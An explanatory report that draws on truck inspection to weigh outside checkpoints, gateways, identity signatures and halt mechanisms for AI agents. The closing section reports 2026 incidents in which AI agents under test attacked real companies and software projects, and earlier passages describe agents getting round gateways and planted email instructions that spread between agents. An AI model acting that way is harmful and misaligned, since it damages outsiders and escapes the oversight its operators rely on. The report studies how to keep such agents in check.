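# Roadside-Style Checkpoints for Halting AI Agents: Lessons from Truck Inspection

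## How roadside truck inspection works and why it is compared with AI agents

In a roadside inspection, an inspector examines a commercial truck and its driver while they are at work on the road. An inspector who finds a serious enough fault can order the truck or driver off the road until the fault is fixed. US inspectors carry out about three million truck and bus inspections a year, and roughly one in five ends with such an order. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates truck and bus safety in the United States. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA) maintains the criteria that inspectors in the United States, Canada and Mexico use to decide whether a truck must stop.

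Truck inspection is compared with AI agents because businesses now give AI systems long tasks without anyone approving each step. It is an open question whether people outside the business should be able to check those systems as they run and stop the ones that break the rules. Outside inspectors have had that power over trucks for decades and have kept counts of how they used it. No published scheme for AI appears to be modeled on truck inspection, so any lessons for AI are inferences, and some of them apply poorly.

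### An AI agent at work

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model uses software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. Suppose a bicycle shop uses an agent to keep its shelves stocked. Each morning the agent reads the stock list, compares prices on suppliers' websites, emails a supplier about a delivery date and pays the invoice. Each request the agent makes to outside software, such as to send the email or make the payment, is a tool call. The shop is the operator, which means it put the agent to work and is responsible for what the agent does. The developer is the organisation that trained the agent's model, and it may not know about the shop.

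If the agent starts paying forged invoices, the shop can switch it off. People disagree about whether outsiders, such as a bank or a regulator, should also be able to switch it off.

### One truck through a weigh station

The trucking counterpart of the shop is the carrier, a company or self-employed driver that runs commercial trucks. When a five-axle tractor-trailer approaches an open weigh station, a sign directs it to pull in. Scales weigh the truck, and at many sites cameras read its number plate and the registration number on its door so that an officer can look up the carrier's record. Some trucks can legally skip the station because a bypass programme has screened them beforehand and signals them to drive past. Many of the others cross the scale and return directly to the road.

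At a weigh station, an officer pulls a few trucks aside to inspect them, for reasons ranging from a poor safety record to a visibly flat tyre. Inspections also result from traffic enforcement. FMCSA's *2024 Pocket Guide to Large Truck and Bus Statistics* (2025) reports 593,547 of these in 2023, about a fifth of all inspections. An inspector working away from a station must first choose a spot that is paved, level, visible to traffic and strong enough to bear the truck, according to CVSA's *North American Standard Level I Inspection Procedure* (2010).

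The level of the inspection determines how much the inspector then examines. The table combines the definitions in CVSA's *All Inspection Levels* with FMCSA's counts for 2023. An out-of-service violation is one serious enough to stop the vehicle or the driver.

| Level | What the inspector examines | Inspections in 2023 | Share with an out-of-service violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Driver and whole vehicle, including underneath | 839,638 | 27.5% |
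| II | Driver and vehicle, without going underneath | 1,057,511 | 27.4% |
| III | Driver, documents and carrier's status | 1,011,089 | 6.3% |
| IV | Usually a single item, for a study | 5,867 | 20.6% |
| V | Vehicle only, with no driver present | 96,326 | 4.9% |
| VI | Certain radioactive shipments | 1,471 | 0.3% |

Inspectors do not assign trucks to levels at random, so the last column does not show which level is best at finding faults. Level VII covers local programmes for vehicles such as school buses and taxis. Level VIII is an electronic inspection in which the truck sends its data wirelessly while moving and no officer deals with the driver. Simplex Group, a compliance vendor, also describes a Level IX for inspections after crashes, which it dates to a CVSA policy revised in April 2026.

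In a Level I inspection, the inspector checks the driver's licence, medical certificate and hours of service, looks for signs of alcohol or drugs, and examines the truck's steering, tyres, lights, cargo and brakes. One CVSA criterion puts a vehicle out of service when at least 20% of its brakes are defective. A five-axle combination has ten brakes, so under this criterion one defective brake is a violation but the truck may drive on, while two put it out of service.

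The inspector now issues a roadside out-of-service order, which bars that one vehicle or driver from continuing until the stated problem is resolved. The legal basis for the vehicle order is a federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 396.9 Inspection of motor vehicles and intermodal equipment in operation*, which applies to any vehicle whose mechanical condition or loading "would likely cause an accident or a breakdown". The inspector marks the truck with an "Out-of-Service Vehicle" sticker, and nobody may remove the sticker or drive the truck until the carrier has made every repair the notice requires. The carrier can still have the truck towed by a vehicle with a crane or hoist. According to guidance in FMCSA's *Section § 396.9* (2020), it can also load the whole truck onto another vehicle.

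Usually the simplest option is to bring a mechanic to the truck. Once the brakes work, the driver may leave. The federal regulation does not require the inspector to recheck the truck, although an inspector who is still at the station can. The driver gives the inspection report to the carrier at the next terminal, or sends it immediately if the terminal is more than 24 hours away. The carrier then has 15 days from the inspection to certify, with an official's signature, that it has corrected all the violations, and it must keep a copy for 12 months.

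Until July 2026, the carrier also had to return the signed form to the state that issued it. After a petition from CVSA, FMCSA dropped this requirement except where a state asks for the form. The agency argued in *Completed Inspection Report Disposition* (2026) that safety would not suffer, since carriers must still correct every violation. It also acknowledged that it did not know how well carriers had complied with the old requirement. The last step therefore relies on the carrier's own word, which affects whether halts stay in effect.

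### Ordinary violations, roadside orders and carrier-wide orders

Most violations do not take a truck or driver off the road. FMCSA reports that inspectors recorded 3,097,660 vehicle violations in 2023, of which 678,529, or 22%, were out-of-service violations. They also recorded 1,131,283 driver violations, of which 222,041, or 20%, were out-of-service. The most common vehicle violation was a required lamp that did not work. The carrier has to fix an ordinary fault like that and certify the repair within the same 15 days, but the truck can keep running in the meantime. An out-of-service fault has to be repaired before the truck moves again. At CVSA's 2025 Roadcheck, an annual inspection drive, brake systems were the leading cause of vehicle out-of-service violations, and tyres were second, with 2,899 violations, or 21.4% of the total.

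Inspectors issue separate out-of-service (OOS) orders for drivers and vehicles. A driver who has used up the legal driving hours must rest, but a rested colleague may take the same truck onward. If the truck has bad brakes, nobody may drive it on. One inspection can produce both orders, and a third for hazardous cargo, according to FMCSA's *Roadside Inspection OOS Rates*.

A carrier-wide out-of-service order, by contrast, comes from the federal government and stops all of a carrier's interstate operations, and in some cases its in-state operations too, even if its trucks are in perfect order. FMCSA's *Motor Carrier Safety Progress Report* (2025) lists about 36,900 such orders for the fiscal year ending in September 2024. Nearly 35,000 went to newly registered carriers that refused or failed a safety audit or could not be reached for one. Another 1,437 were for unpaid penalties. Only 512 followed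 a finding that the carrier was unsatisfactory or unfit, and two followed a finding that it was an imminent hazard. FMCSA can shut down a whole company at once as an imminent hazard, but it hardly ever does. It uses carrier-wide orders mainly against carriers that have not let it check them or have not paid.

Both kinds of order can come up in a roadside inspection. A Level III inspection includes the carrier's status, and a Level VIII inspection must include any federal out-of-service order against the carrier, so an inspector can find that a truck with sound brakes belongs to a carrier that is not allowed to operate.

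### How often inspectors stop trucks

FMCSA's pocket guide lists 3,011,902 truck and bus inspections in 2023, the last full calendar year it covers. State officers conducted 2.94 million of them. Inspectors found out-of-service violations in 450,477 vehicle inspections (22.6%) and 185,640 driver inspections (6.4%), and some inspections found both kinds. The guide's counts by level add up to 590,953 inspections with at least one out-of-service violation, just under 20% of all inspections. Inspections fell from 3.47 million in 2019 to 2.58 million in 2020 and had not fully recovered by 2023.

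FMCSA reports 2,999,934 inspections for fiscal year 2024. Excluding buses, which have much lower out-of-service rates, inspectors put 24.1% of the vehicles and 6.1% of the drivers out of service. The rates were nearly the same in the first half of fiscal 2025, at 24.2% and 5.9%. FMCSA's *Welcome to A&I*, a statistics page updated in July 2026, gives a newer total of 3,172,123 inspections. The total is undated but appears beside crash data for 2025, so it is probably from that year. CVSA's *Inspections* puts the number for all of North America at about four million a year.

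Inspectors order about 450,000 vehicles off the road each year, fewer than the 700,000-plus reported in the FreightWaves article *FMCSA Counts Inspections. Nobody Counts Compliance*. The article gives roughly 3.3 million inspections a year, with 21.6% of vehicles and 6.7% of drivers put out of service in 2024. It gets its higher total by applying the vehicle rate to every inspection, including the million or so that cover only the driver and documents. FMCSA calculates that rate from vehicle inspections alone, of which there were just under two million in 2023.

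None of these rates measures the share of all trucks on the road that is unfit to drive. Officers pick many of the trucks they inspect because something already looks wrong.

### Matching trucks to agents

The table pairs roles and powers in truck inspection with ones that could exist for AI agents. In several rows, nothing like the AI version is in general use.

| Trucking | AI agents |
|---|---|
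| Carrier | Operator |
| Truck on the road, with its driver | One running agent |
| Truck manufacturer | Developer |
| Registration number | Agent identifier: a credential that lets others recognise an agent and trace it to a responsible operator |
| Weigh station | Outside checkpoint: a point where someone other than the operator can examine a running agent and stop it |
| Roadside out-of-service order | Halt of one running agent |
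| Carrier-wide out-of-service order | Halt of all of one operator's agents |

The registration number links what an inspector finds on one truck to the company behind it, and the results build up over time into a public record. In January 2026, for example, FMCSA's profile page *New Bern Transport Corporation* listed the carrier's vehicle out-of-service rate as 11.1%, against a national average of 23.2%. Without a similar identifier for AI agents, the people running a checkpoint could stop an agent and learn nothing about who had sent it or what that operator's other agents had done.

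The comparison in the manufacturers row is looser. A truck maker normally plays no part in running a truck after selling it, but many AI developers run the model on their own servers for as long as the agent operates, so they can cut off an operator's agents.

The first of the larger gaps is copying. An out-of-service sticker works because the worn brakes are only on that truck, and a carrier that wants to replace it has to find a second truck and a driver. The bicycle shop could start another copy of its agent in seconds, with the same model, instructions and fault. An order against one copy would then achieve little, so the carrier-wide order looks like the closer precedent, although it is rarely issued on safety grounds. Copying does help an inspector in one way, because a fault in one copy is probably present in the rest. Examining a single copy could therefore reveal far more about an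 operator's agents than inspecting one truck's brakes would reveal about a fleet.

Agents also act much faster than trucks. A truck takes hours to travel between weigh stations and can be parked while an inspector crawls underneath, but the agent's payment to a forged supplier may be complete before any person has looked at it. A check meant to prevent that harm has to run automatically, before the tool call goes through. The closest equivalent in trucking is the Level VIII electronic inspection, which CVSA defines as covering the driver's identity and licence, the hours worked, the vehicle's location, and the carrier's registration and authority. It does not cover the brakes or steering, so a person still has to inspect the condition of the truck. Checks on agents may well divide in the same way, with identity and permissions quick to verify and the soundness of what the agent is doing much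 slower to judge.

A truck is always in one jurisdiction, where an officer of that jurisdiction can inspect it in person, and it crosses national borders at known points. The shop's agent may run on servers in a second country and pay a supplier in a third within a minute, so it is far from obvious which country's inspectors have jurisdiction over it.

Finally, weigh stations depend on the limited number of routes that can take a loaded tractor-trailer. Much of the truck traffic passes a station on a main route, even though some drivers avoid it. An AI agent that is blocked from one service may reach the same goal through another. Some of its actions do have to pass through points where they can be blocked, such as a payment, which usually goes through a bank or card network that can refuse it. But an agent that only reads websites and sends messages may never pass through such a point.

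## Where a running AI agent can be checked and what halting it means

Suppose the bicycle shop's agent has to restock brake pads. It does the job in ten tool calls, and before each one it asks the model what to do next:

1. Read the stock list, which shows four sets of pads left.
2. Compare prices on three suppliers' websites.
3. Open the shop's supplier file, which holds confidential trade prices and the suppliers' bank details.
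4. Email the cheapest supplier to ask for a delivery date.
5. Read the reply.
6. Place the order on the supplier's website.
7. Enter the order in the shop's accounts and stock list.
8. Read the invoice that arrives by email.
9. Compare the amount on the invoice with the order.
10. Pay the invoice by bank transfer.

A criminal has broken into the supplier's email and forged the invoice, changing only the bank account number, so the amount matches the order. The shop will pay the criminal unless somebody intervenes.

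The task touches six possible runtime checkpoints, places where someone could examine the agent and stop it.

| Point of contact | What is visible there | What someone there can stop | What escapes notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's interface | The agent's instructions, and the history it sends with each call | The agent's next decision | Whether the tools did what the agent asked |
| Operator's tool gateway | All ten tool calls, in order | Any tool call, before it runs | Actions that go round the gateway |
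| Issuer of credentials | Which services the agent may use, and until when | New or continued access to a service | What the agent does with its access |
| Cloud host | The customer's account, computing use and network connections | The whole machine | The purpose of any one action |
| Supplier's website | Steps 2 and 6 | A page request or an order | The rest of the task, and often who sent the agent |
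| Bank or payment network | Step 10: payer, payee and amount | The payment | The supplier file that shows the account is wrong |

The gateway gives the fullest view, but it normally belongs to the shop. Outside the shop, only the company that serves the model can see anything close to the whole task, because the agent sends the results of earlier steps back to the model to get the next one. The bank can stop the one step that does the damage, but it has little information to judge that step by, since a payment of a plausible amount to a new account looks like ordinary trade.

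### Checks at the model and the cloud host

Some checks at the model's interface monitor activity without stopping it. Cloudflare, which carries and filters website traffic, runs a gateway that passes requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and its own service. IDM's *Every AI Request Gets a Name Attached* describes a gateway feature that compares each account's spending with its past spending. A $50 session stands out if the agent normally spends $5, while a $500 jump by a heavy user can be routine. The feature flags unusual accounts for an administrator but does not block them. It would not help the bicycle shop, because an agent uses the model no more to pay a forged invoice than to pay a real one.

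The cloud host can switch off the machine the agent runs on, but it normally cannot tell whether the agent is on step 2 or step 10. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses proposals that would make cloud companies verify their customers' identity, as banks do, before selling them large amounts of computing to train models. Extending that duty to models in use is harder because the requests are small and numerous, and many are generated by programs.

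Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use, and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production. That rating covers only whether the technology exists. It holds if the organisation deploying the model cooperates and its users have limited skill, and Ansari finds no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that deploys a model itself. An operator can also remove a model's internal safeguards by retraining it, although controls on the surrounding platform may survive. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, as a second rater scored only seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five. They also leave out openly available models run on an operator's own hardware. If the bicycle shop ran its agent that way, it could not be checked through a developer's interface or by a cloud host.

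### Rules that depend on the whole path

An ordinary permission system at the gateway asks whether the agent may use a given tool. The shop's agent may open the supplier file and may send email, so a permission system lets it do both, even if it then emails one supplier another supplier's trade prices. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that a rule against such a leak has to take account of the agent's path, meaning the sequence of steps it has completed. They write each rule, or policy, as a function:

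πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The score is the probability that the agent's next action would break policy j. A is the agent, with registered details such as its owner and purpose. Pᵢ is the path so far, up to step i. The proposed action is s*, which includes what the agent wants to send but not the result, since the action has not happened yet. Σ holds facts about all the operator's agents together, such as which of them have opened confidential files. The same inputs must always produce the same score, so that an auditor can later reproduce the decision.

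A permission system is the special case in which the function ignores the path and returns 0 for an allowed type of action and 1 for any other. An instruction in the agent's prompt never to reveal trade prices does not count as a policy, because it makes a leak less likely but cannot block one that the agent proposes.

At step 4, when the agent wants to email the supplier, two policies from the paper apply. One of them limits leaks. The operator labels its data by sensitivity, and any action that sends data outside scores the highest level the agent has read so far, divided by the top of the scale. If the shop rates its supplier file at 3 out of 5 and everything else at 0, the email scores 0.6. The same email would have scored 0 before step 3. The other policy limits the length of a task, with a score that rises evenly until it reaches 1 at a maximum number of steps. If the shop sets the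 maximum at 50 and counts only tool calls, the three completed steps give 3/50, or 0.06. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores of all policies as follows:

vᵢ = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − πⱼ)

For the email this gives 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.06) = 0.624. The operator decides which scores let the action go ahead, which make the gateway pause the agent and ask a person, and which make it block the action and end the task. If the shop allows actions scoring below 0.5 and blocks those scoring 0.9 or higher, the email waits for the owner, who finds that it asks a harmless question about delivery.

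This false alarm would recur at step 6 and pause the order, because the highest sensitivity the agent has read never falls during a task and approval does not affect the leak policy. At step 10, if a payment counts as sending data, the score is 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.18) = 0.672, and the payment pauses whether the invoice is forged or genuine. An owner who has already approved two harmless requests may well approve this one without reading it closely. Kaptein and colleagues warn that reviewers who face too many requests, or too much context under time pressure, can start approving requests without proper scrutiny.

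To catch the forgery, the shop needs a more specific policy. It could return 1 if the account number in the proposed payment differs from the one the agent read at step 3 and nobody has confirmed the change, and 0 otherwise. The combined score for the forged invoice is then 1 whatever the other policies return, so the gateway blocks the payment. The paper does not include this policy, but it fits the function and requires the path. The bank could not apply it without seeing the shop's supplier file.

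The shared information, Σ, matters once the shop runs several copies of its agent. If two copies receive the same invoice, neither copy's path contains the other's payment, so only shared information can show that the shop is about to pay twice. Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein and Khan work, has built a system like this. Its shared information updates with a delay, so it may miss violations when many agents act at once.

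Three of the paper's eight example policies don't require a path. Before the task starts, a gateway can check whether anyone has altered the agent since it was registered, whether it has a documented owner and purpose, and whether it is running within permitted hours. An outside body could probably run these checks without seeing the shop's trade prices, much as a truck inspector checks a driver's papers without opening the cargo. The policy that catches the forged invoice would require the shop to share far more information.

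The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent of one another. Many low scores can also combine into a high one. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.64, slightly more than the email scored after the agent had read a confidential file. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that Kyvvu's scores indicate how serious a concern is, since nobody has yet checked them against actual violation rates. The paper reports no experiments.

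All of this also assumes that the agent cannot avoid the gateway. An agent that can write and run code might contact the bank's software directly. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, try to prevent this by giving the agent no passwords or keys. The agent proposes an action, a gateway allows or denies it, and a separate component carries out the allowed actions using credentials that only it holds. In their example, an agent whose job is to look up two weeks of share prices tries to place an order with a broker. The gateway refuses, and if the log then shows any lasting effect from the refused request, the whole run fails verification. This test would miss an effect that was never logged, so nothing else may hold the credentials.

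Their prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task, so this kind of check need not slow an agent noticeably. The check limits what a deceived agent can do but does not detect the deception. If the shop has authorised its agent to pay suppliers' invoices in general, the check allows the agent to pay the forged one.

### Five checkpoints around a single action

Agents run on many kinds of software, and the same payment may appear as a typed command in one and as a tool call in another. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes a common record for such actions, which the system builds up at five checkpoints. For the payment at step 10 they would work like this:

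1. Before the payment, the system decides whether to allow it, allow it with a warning, block it, simulate it first or hold it for approval. The decision depends on where the effects land: who owns the destination, whose account the agent is using, and whether anyone can reverse the action.
2. The system opens a record of the payment, to which all later evidence attaches.
3. It records what the agent assumed, for example that the invoice came from the supplier.
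4. If the rules require approval, the agent waits for a person.
5. The system records the outcome. A payment that it blocked, or that the agent abandoned, leaves a record too.

An investigator could see from the agent's recorded assumptions that it took the account number from the invoice and not from the supplier file. Truck inspectors write a report of each inspection, but they have no comparable record of what the driver believed.

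Wang also requires the system to indicate whether an approval could have stopped the action. In the strongest case, the action cannot take effect until someone approves it. Some agent software reports an action only after taking it, so an approval comes too late to stop it. In intermediate cases, another company's software may enforce the decision, or the agent's own software may carry out the action without any firm barrier. An outside inspector would need to know which arrangement applies, because any of them can produce a record that shows an approval.

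Wang tested the system by replaying 24 scenarios in each of four kinds of agent software, 96 runs in total. The system chose the intended response every time, compared with 58% for a set of fixed rules and 38% for a single risk score. The fixed rules also caught every severe case, but only 40% of their blocks were correct. Wang designed both the system and the test and keeps the scenarios private, so the perfect score mainly shows that the system follows its own categories. Two other results are more informative. The system's accuracy fell to 87.5% without information about where an action's effects land. It also obtained only about 52% of the records it expected from the agents' software, because some of that software reports little or nothing during an action.

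### How a website recognises an agent

When the order reaches the supplier's website at step 6, the supplier may not know that software sent it, or whose software it was. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the server. The Web Bot Auth protocol partly addresses this by letting agents sign their requests.

Meunier and Major (2026) set out the protocol in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. The company that provides the agent holds a private key and publishes a matching public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address. The website fetches the public key from there, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature. A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the message, but it does not show who operates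 the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the order.

The signature also may not cover the whole order. At a minimum it covers the website's name, and a signature that covers only the name can be copied and attached to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. A provider can extend the signature to cover the particular page and, with an extra field, the contents of the request. Without that field, someone who intercepted an order for ten sets of brake pads could change it to a hundred and the signature would still be valid.

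For shared agents, the signature identifies the platform rather than the customer using it. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines a signed agent as one that an end user generally directs, while the platform it runs on signs the requests. A website that blocks the signature therefore blocks every customer of that platform. This is like a truck door that shows the leasing company's name instead of the carrier's registration number. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that, as a partial remedy, Cloudflare's customers can use a scrambled user number from November 2026 to act against one account behind a shared agent.

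Adoption is at an early stage. The IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet, had planned for its working group to submit finished specifications in April 2026, but the group's current text, dated 1 September 2026, is still a draft. Some of Google's agents had started using the protocol by May, according to the company's *Changelog*. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that the company does not yet sign every request and advises websites to keep their older methods of identification. Meta's shopping agent, Muse, began signing some requests around 12 October, Rijo reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026). That date comes from a researcher at DataDome, a company that detects automated traffic, who still saw relatively few signed requests at the end of the month.

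Most web requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major stress that a website can infer nothing about the sender from a missing one. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) recommends three checks on each request that matters: who sent it, whether the person behind the agent allowed this exact action, and whether the action is within the service's own limits. Loosemore would refuse an agent that declares itself but has no signature. However, an agent working inside a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer, and then only the service's own limits still work. The supplier could cap the size of an order, and the bank could ask the shop's owner to confirm any payment to a new account. This would give the owner a chance to catch the forged invoice even if the bank didn't know an agent was involved.

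### Five grades of halt

Refusing a single action is the lightest halt. If the gateway or the bank refuses the forged payment, the criminal gets nothing, but the real supplier has shipped the pads and is still waiting for its money. The agent may also try another way to pay, such as the shop's credit card, so it matters whether a refusal also ends the task. In Kaptein and colleagues' scheme, a block ends the task and alerts someone, but a bank that declines a transfer cannot control what the agent does next.

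Pausing the agent with its state saved leaves less of the task undone. The gateway stores the nine completed steps, the owner phones the supplier to check the account number, and the agent continues from step 10 with the right one. The saved information can go out of date during a pause. If the agent had paused at step 5 for a week, the price from step 2 might no longer apply, and the agent would have to check it again before ordering. Saving the state also requires control of the software that runs the agent, so the bank can hold the payment but cannot save the agent's place in the task.

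Revoking a credential removes the agent's access to a service, whatever step it has reached. Suppose the shop's identity provider cancels all the agent's access just after step 6. The supplier has the order, but the agent never entered it in the shop's accounts or stock list. The next morning another copy of the agent, with fresh credentials, reads that four sets are left and orders more. Revocation does not undo earlier actions. Under the rules of Rhodes and Kang, an action that was valid when taken remains valid after revocation.

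Deleting an agent's signing key can also be slow to take effect. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. The provider can delete the key from its published list, but websites keep accepting it until they refresh their stored copies, and the sample list in the draft allows them to keep a copy for 24 hours. The provider has no way to notify them sooner. A truck inspector's sticker, by contrast, works immediately because it is on the truck. Deleting a key also affects every agent that signs with it.

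Suspending the operator's account is closer to a carrier-wide order. When the developer or the cloud host cuts off the bicycle shop, all copies of the purchasing agent stop, along with any other agent the shop runs there, such as one that answers customers' questions. This keeps a faulty agent from restarting as a new copy, at least until the shop opens an account elsewhere. Each agent stops at whatever point it has reached in its task. If the shop kept its task records with the same provider, the owner may also lose access to the information needed to finish the work by hand.

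Withdrawing a model version has a wider effect than either kind of truck order, because when the developer stops serving the version, every agent that depends on it stops at once. Thousands of shops could be left with orders they have placed but not recorded, or goods they have received but not paid for. Some could switch to another model and continue from a saved path, although a different model may not take the same next step. Copies of an openly available model would keep running, because the developer does not control them.

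### When stopping does more harm than continuing

In the purchasing task, the effect of a halt depends on its timing. Up to step 5 the agent has bought nothing, so the shop loses some time if the agent is stopped. Right after step 6, a halt leaves an order that the shop has no record of. If someone became suspicious of the agent at that point, it would be safer to let it finish step 7 and then stop it before the payment.

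Other tasks have more dangerous gaps between steps. If the shop's agent takes the website offline to update prices and is halted before it restores the site, the shop loses online sales until somebody notices. An agent replacing a compromised password could be halted after it cancels the old one but before it gives staff the new one. In such cases, finishing the next step does less harm than stopping, unless that step is itself the dangerous one.

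Truck inspectors face a simpler form of this problem. They choose a safe spot before they inspect, so that a truck with bad brakes can wait there for a mechanic. An AI agent's operator would need to mark equivalent points in advance, where no action is half complete, because an outside body that sees only one step cannot find them by itself.

The framework of Kaptein and colleagues weighs the benefit of a halt against the work lost. The operator tries to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping expected violations below a set limit, because a gateway that blocked everything would prevent all violations but also all useful work. But the framework never gives a task a value below zero, so it would treat stopping the agent with the website offline as no worse than stopping it before it began. To represent that difference, the framework would have to allow negative values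 for tasks that a halt leaves in a harmful state.

A checkpoint that breaks down raises the same issue. Kaptein and colleagues hold that if the gateway fails, agents should stop by default wherever regulations require guaranteed control. Meunier and Major choose the opposite default for identity checks. They say websites that cannot reach a provider's list of keys should keep using their stored copy, because otherwise one company's outage would cut off its agents everywhere at once. If an outside checkpoint served many operators and stopped agents whenever it failed, one outage would stop all of those operators' agents, each at an arbitrary step.

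The default could instead depend on the action. A payment should wait until the checkpoint works again, because a supplier can usually wait an hour for its money and a bank transfer can be hard to recover. Putting the shop's website back online should go ahead without waiting.

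## The case for checkpoints run by outside bodies

Much of the argument for controls outside the operator comes from Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and a changing group of co-authors. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares agent safety to road safety, which relies both on training drivers and on traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras that change the road for everyone. Much safety research on agents resembles driver training, because it tries to make the agent itself behave well. The paper proposes building up the equivalent of those road features, which it calls agent infrastructure, meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how they deal with the rest of the world.

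Several parts of the proposal could help halt agents. Identity binding ties an agent's actions to a person or company, as number plates and registries tie cars to drivers. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it when someone needs redress. Agent identifiers would let a service act against only the agent causing harm. An agent channel separates agents' traffic from people's. If harmful instructions start to spread from agent to agent, a payment service could close its agent channel and keep serving human customers.

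None of this amounts to an inspector with the authority to stop any agent, and the group's earlier papers are cautious. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) recommends limited experiments, in which a payment service might slow down agents that lack an identifier but would still serve them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses identifiers, live monitoring and activity logs, and calls for more study of their effects on privacy and the concentration of power before anyone adopts them. An argument for outside checkpoints that can halt agents has to go further than these papers, although it can take most of its steps from them.

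Operators also cannot manage alone when their agents deal with agents run by other organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's industry department, sorts systems of agents by how much governance they share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can stop any of them, as when the bicycle shop's purchasing agent deals only with its bookkeeping agent. Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared setting with agreed rules, such as a marketplace for bicycle parts, and no single organisation controls the whole system. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, as when the shop's agent emails an unknown supplier's agent.

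With each of these moves, more of the useful controls lie outside the operator's reach. Reid and colleagues also identify gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions are well placed to close. They make no policy recommendations, so they do not call for government checkpoints. Their framework also leaves out failures caused by people breaking the agreed rules. Trucks are inspected in large part because some people do break the rules, so the framework offers a stronger case for shared controls among operators who mean to comply than for policing those who don't.

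### From harm to others to a power to halt

An operator that lets its agent run without pauses gets its work done sooner, and if the agent damages someone else's business, that business may bear much of the loss. Chan, Ezell and colleagues point out that an operator may be reluctant to stop even a malfunctioning agent if stopping would put it behind competitors. The infrastructure paper argues that the market may not supply enough oversight. It compares AI companies with social media companies, which have not given users fine control over how sensational their feeds are and could lose advertising revenue if they did.

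People harmed by an AI agent usually cannot see the harm coming. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents can automatically record their own activity, which in some ways makes them easier to monitor than human employees. But the operator or its suppliers normally hold those records. Chan, Kolt and colleagues observe that an outsider who is harmed may not know whom to investigate or whom to contact to have the agent shut down.

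The operator also does not see what its agent's messages do to other people's agents. Suppose a criminal's email plants harmful instructions in the bicycle shop's agent, which passes them on to three suppliers' agents. The shop's log shows three emails to suppliers, and each supplier sees one email from a customer. Someone who could see all of that traffic would be much more likely to notice the instructions spreading.

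Shared points of passage, such as payment networks and marketplaces, deal with many operators and can hold them all to one standard, so a careful operator need not lose business to a careless one. Web browsers did something similar when they began to warn users about sites without encrypted connections. According to Chan, Kolt and colleagues, encryption became normal without central enforcement because browsers, search engines and other organisations pushed for it together.

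How well a shared standard works depends on the body that applies it. The infrastructure paper gives the example of TRUSTe, later renamed TrustArc, which often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. An outside checkpoint that passed agents without checking them could be worse than no checkpoint, because people would trust those agents.

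A fine or a lawsuit comes long after the agent has acted. Chan and colleagues propose ways to reverse some actions, such as mistaken payments, but they accept that nobody can reverse a physical injury. The same seems true of stolen data once someone has copied it. Easy reversal could also make operators less careful, because whoever runs the reversal system would have to deal with their mistakes. Halting the agent early enough avoids both problems. Truck inspection relies on the same reasoning, although finding out whether roadside orders prevent crashes requires checking the records.

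### Who noticed the 2026 testing incidents

In 2026, agents harmed or threatened outsiders in ways that test this argument. AI companies measure how well their models can break into computers by having them attack fictional targets, but in several of these tests, agents targeted real ones. Anthropic and OpenAI reported cases in July, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported another at Meta. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, according to a news item quoted by Willison (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, also had an incident.

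Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI had removed or reduced the safeguards that normally block attacks, because they wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary agents do such things, but better evidence of who notices when one does.

| Incident | Who noticed | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: an agent published a malicious software package | The public registry's security systems, in under an hour | The registry removed the package, which 15 real systems had already run |
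| Anthropic: agents attacked a company that shared a fictional target's name | Anthropic, in a later review | No outside intervention |
| Anthropic: an agent broke into an unrelated company's application | Anthropic, in the same review | The agent stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| OpenAI: agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets | Hugging Face, within days | Hugging Face contained the intrusion |
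| AISI: an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project | A project maintainer and AISI's security team | The maintainer refused the code, and AISI ended all the runs |

The operators had the best chance to intervene. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) reports that its runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Yet it found the first three incidents only on 24 July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds that the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. In a fourth incident, which occurred in January and was discovered in August, the run continued even though the agent tried eight times to abort its task.

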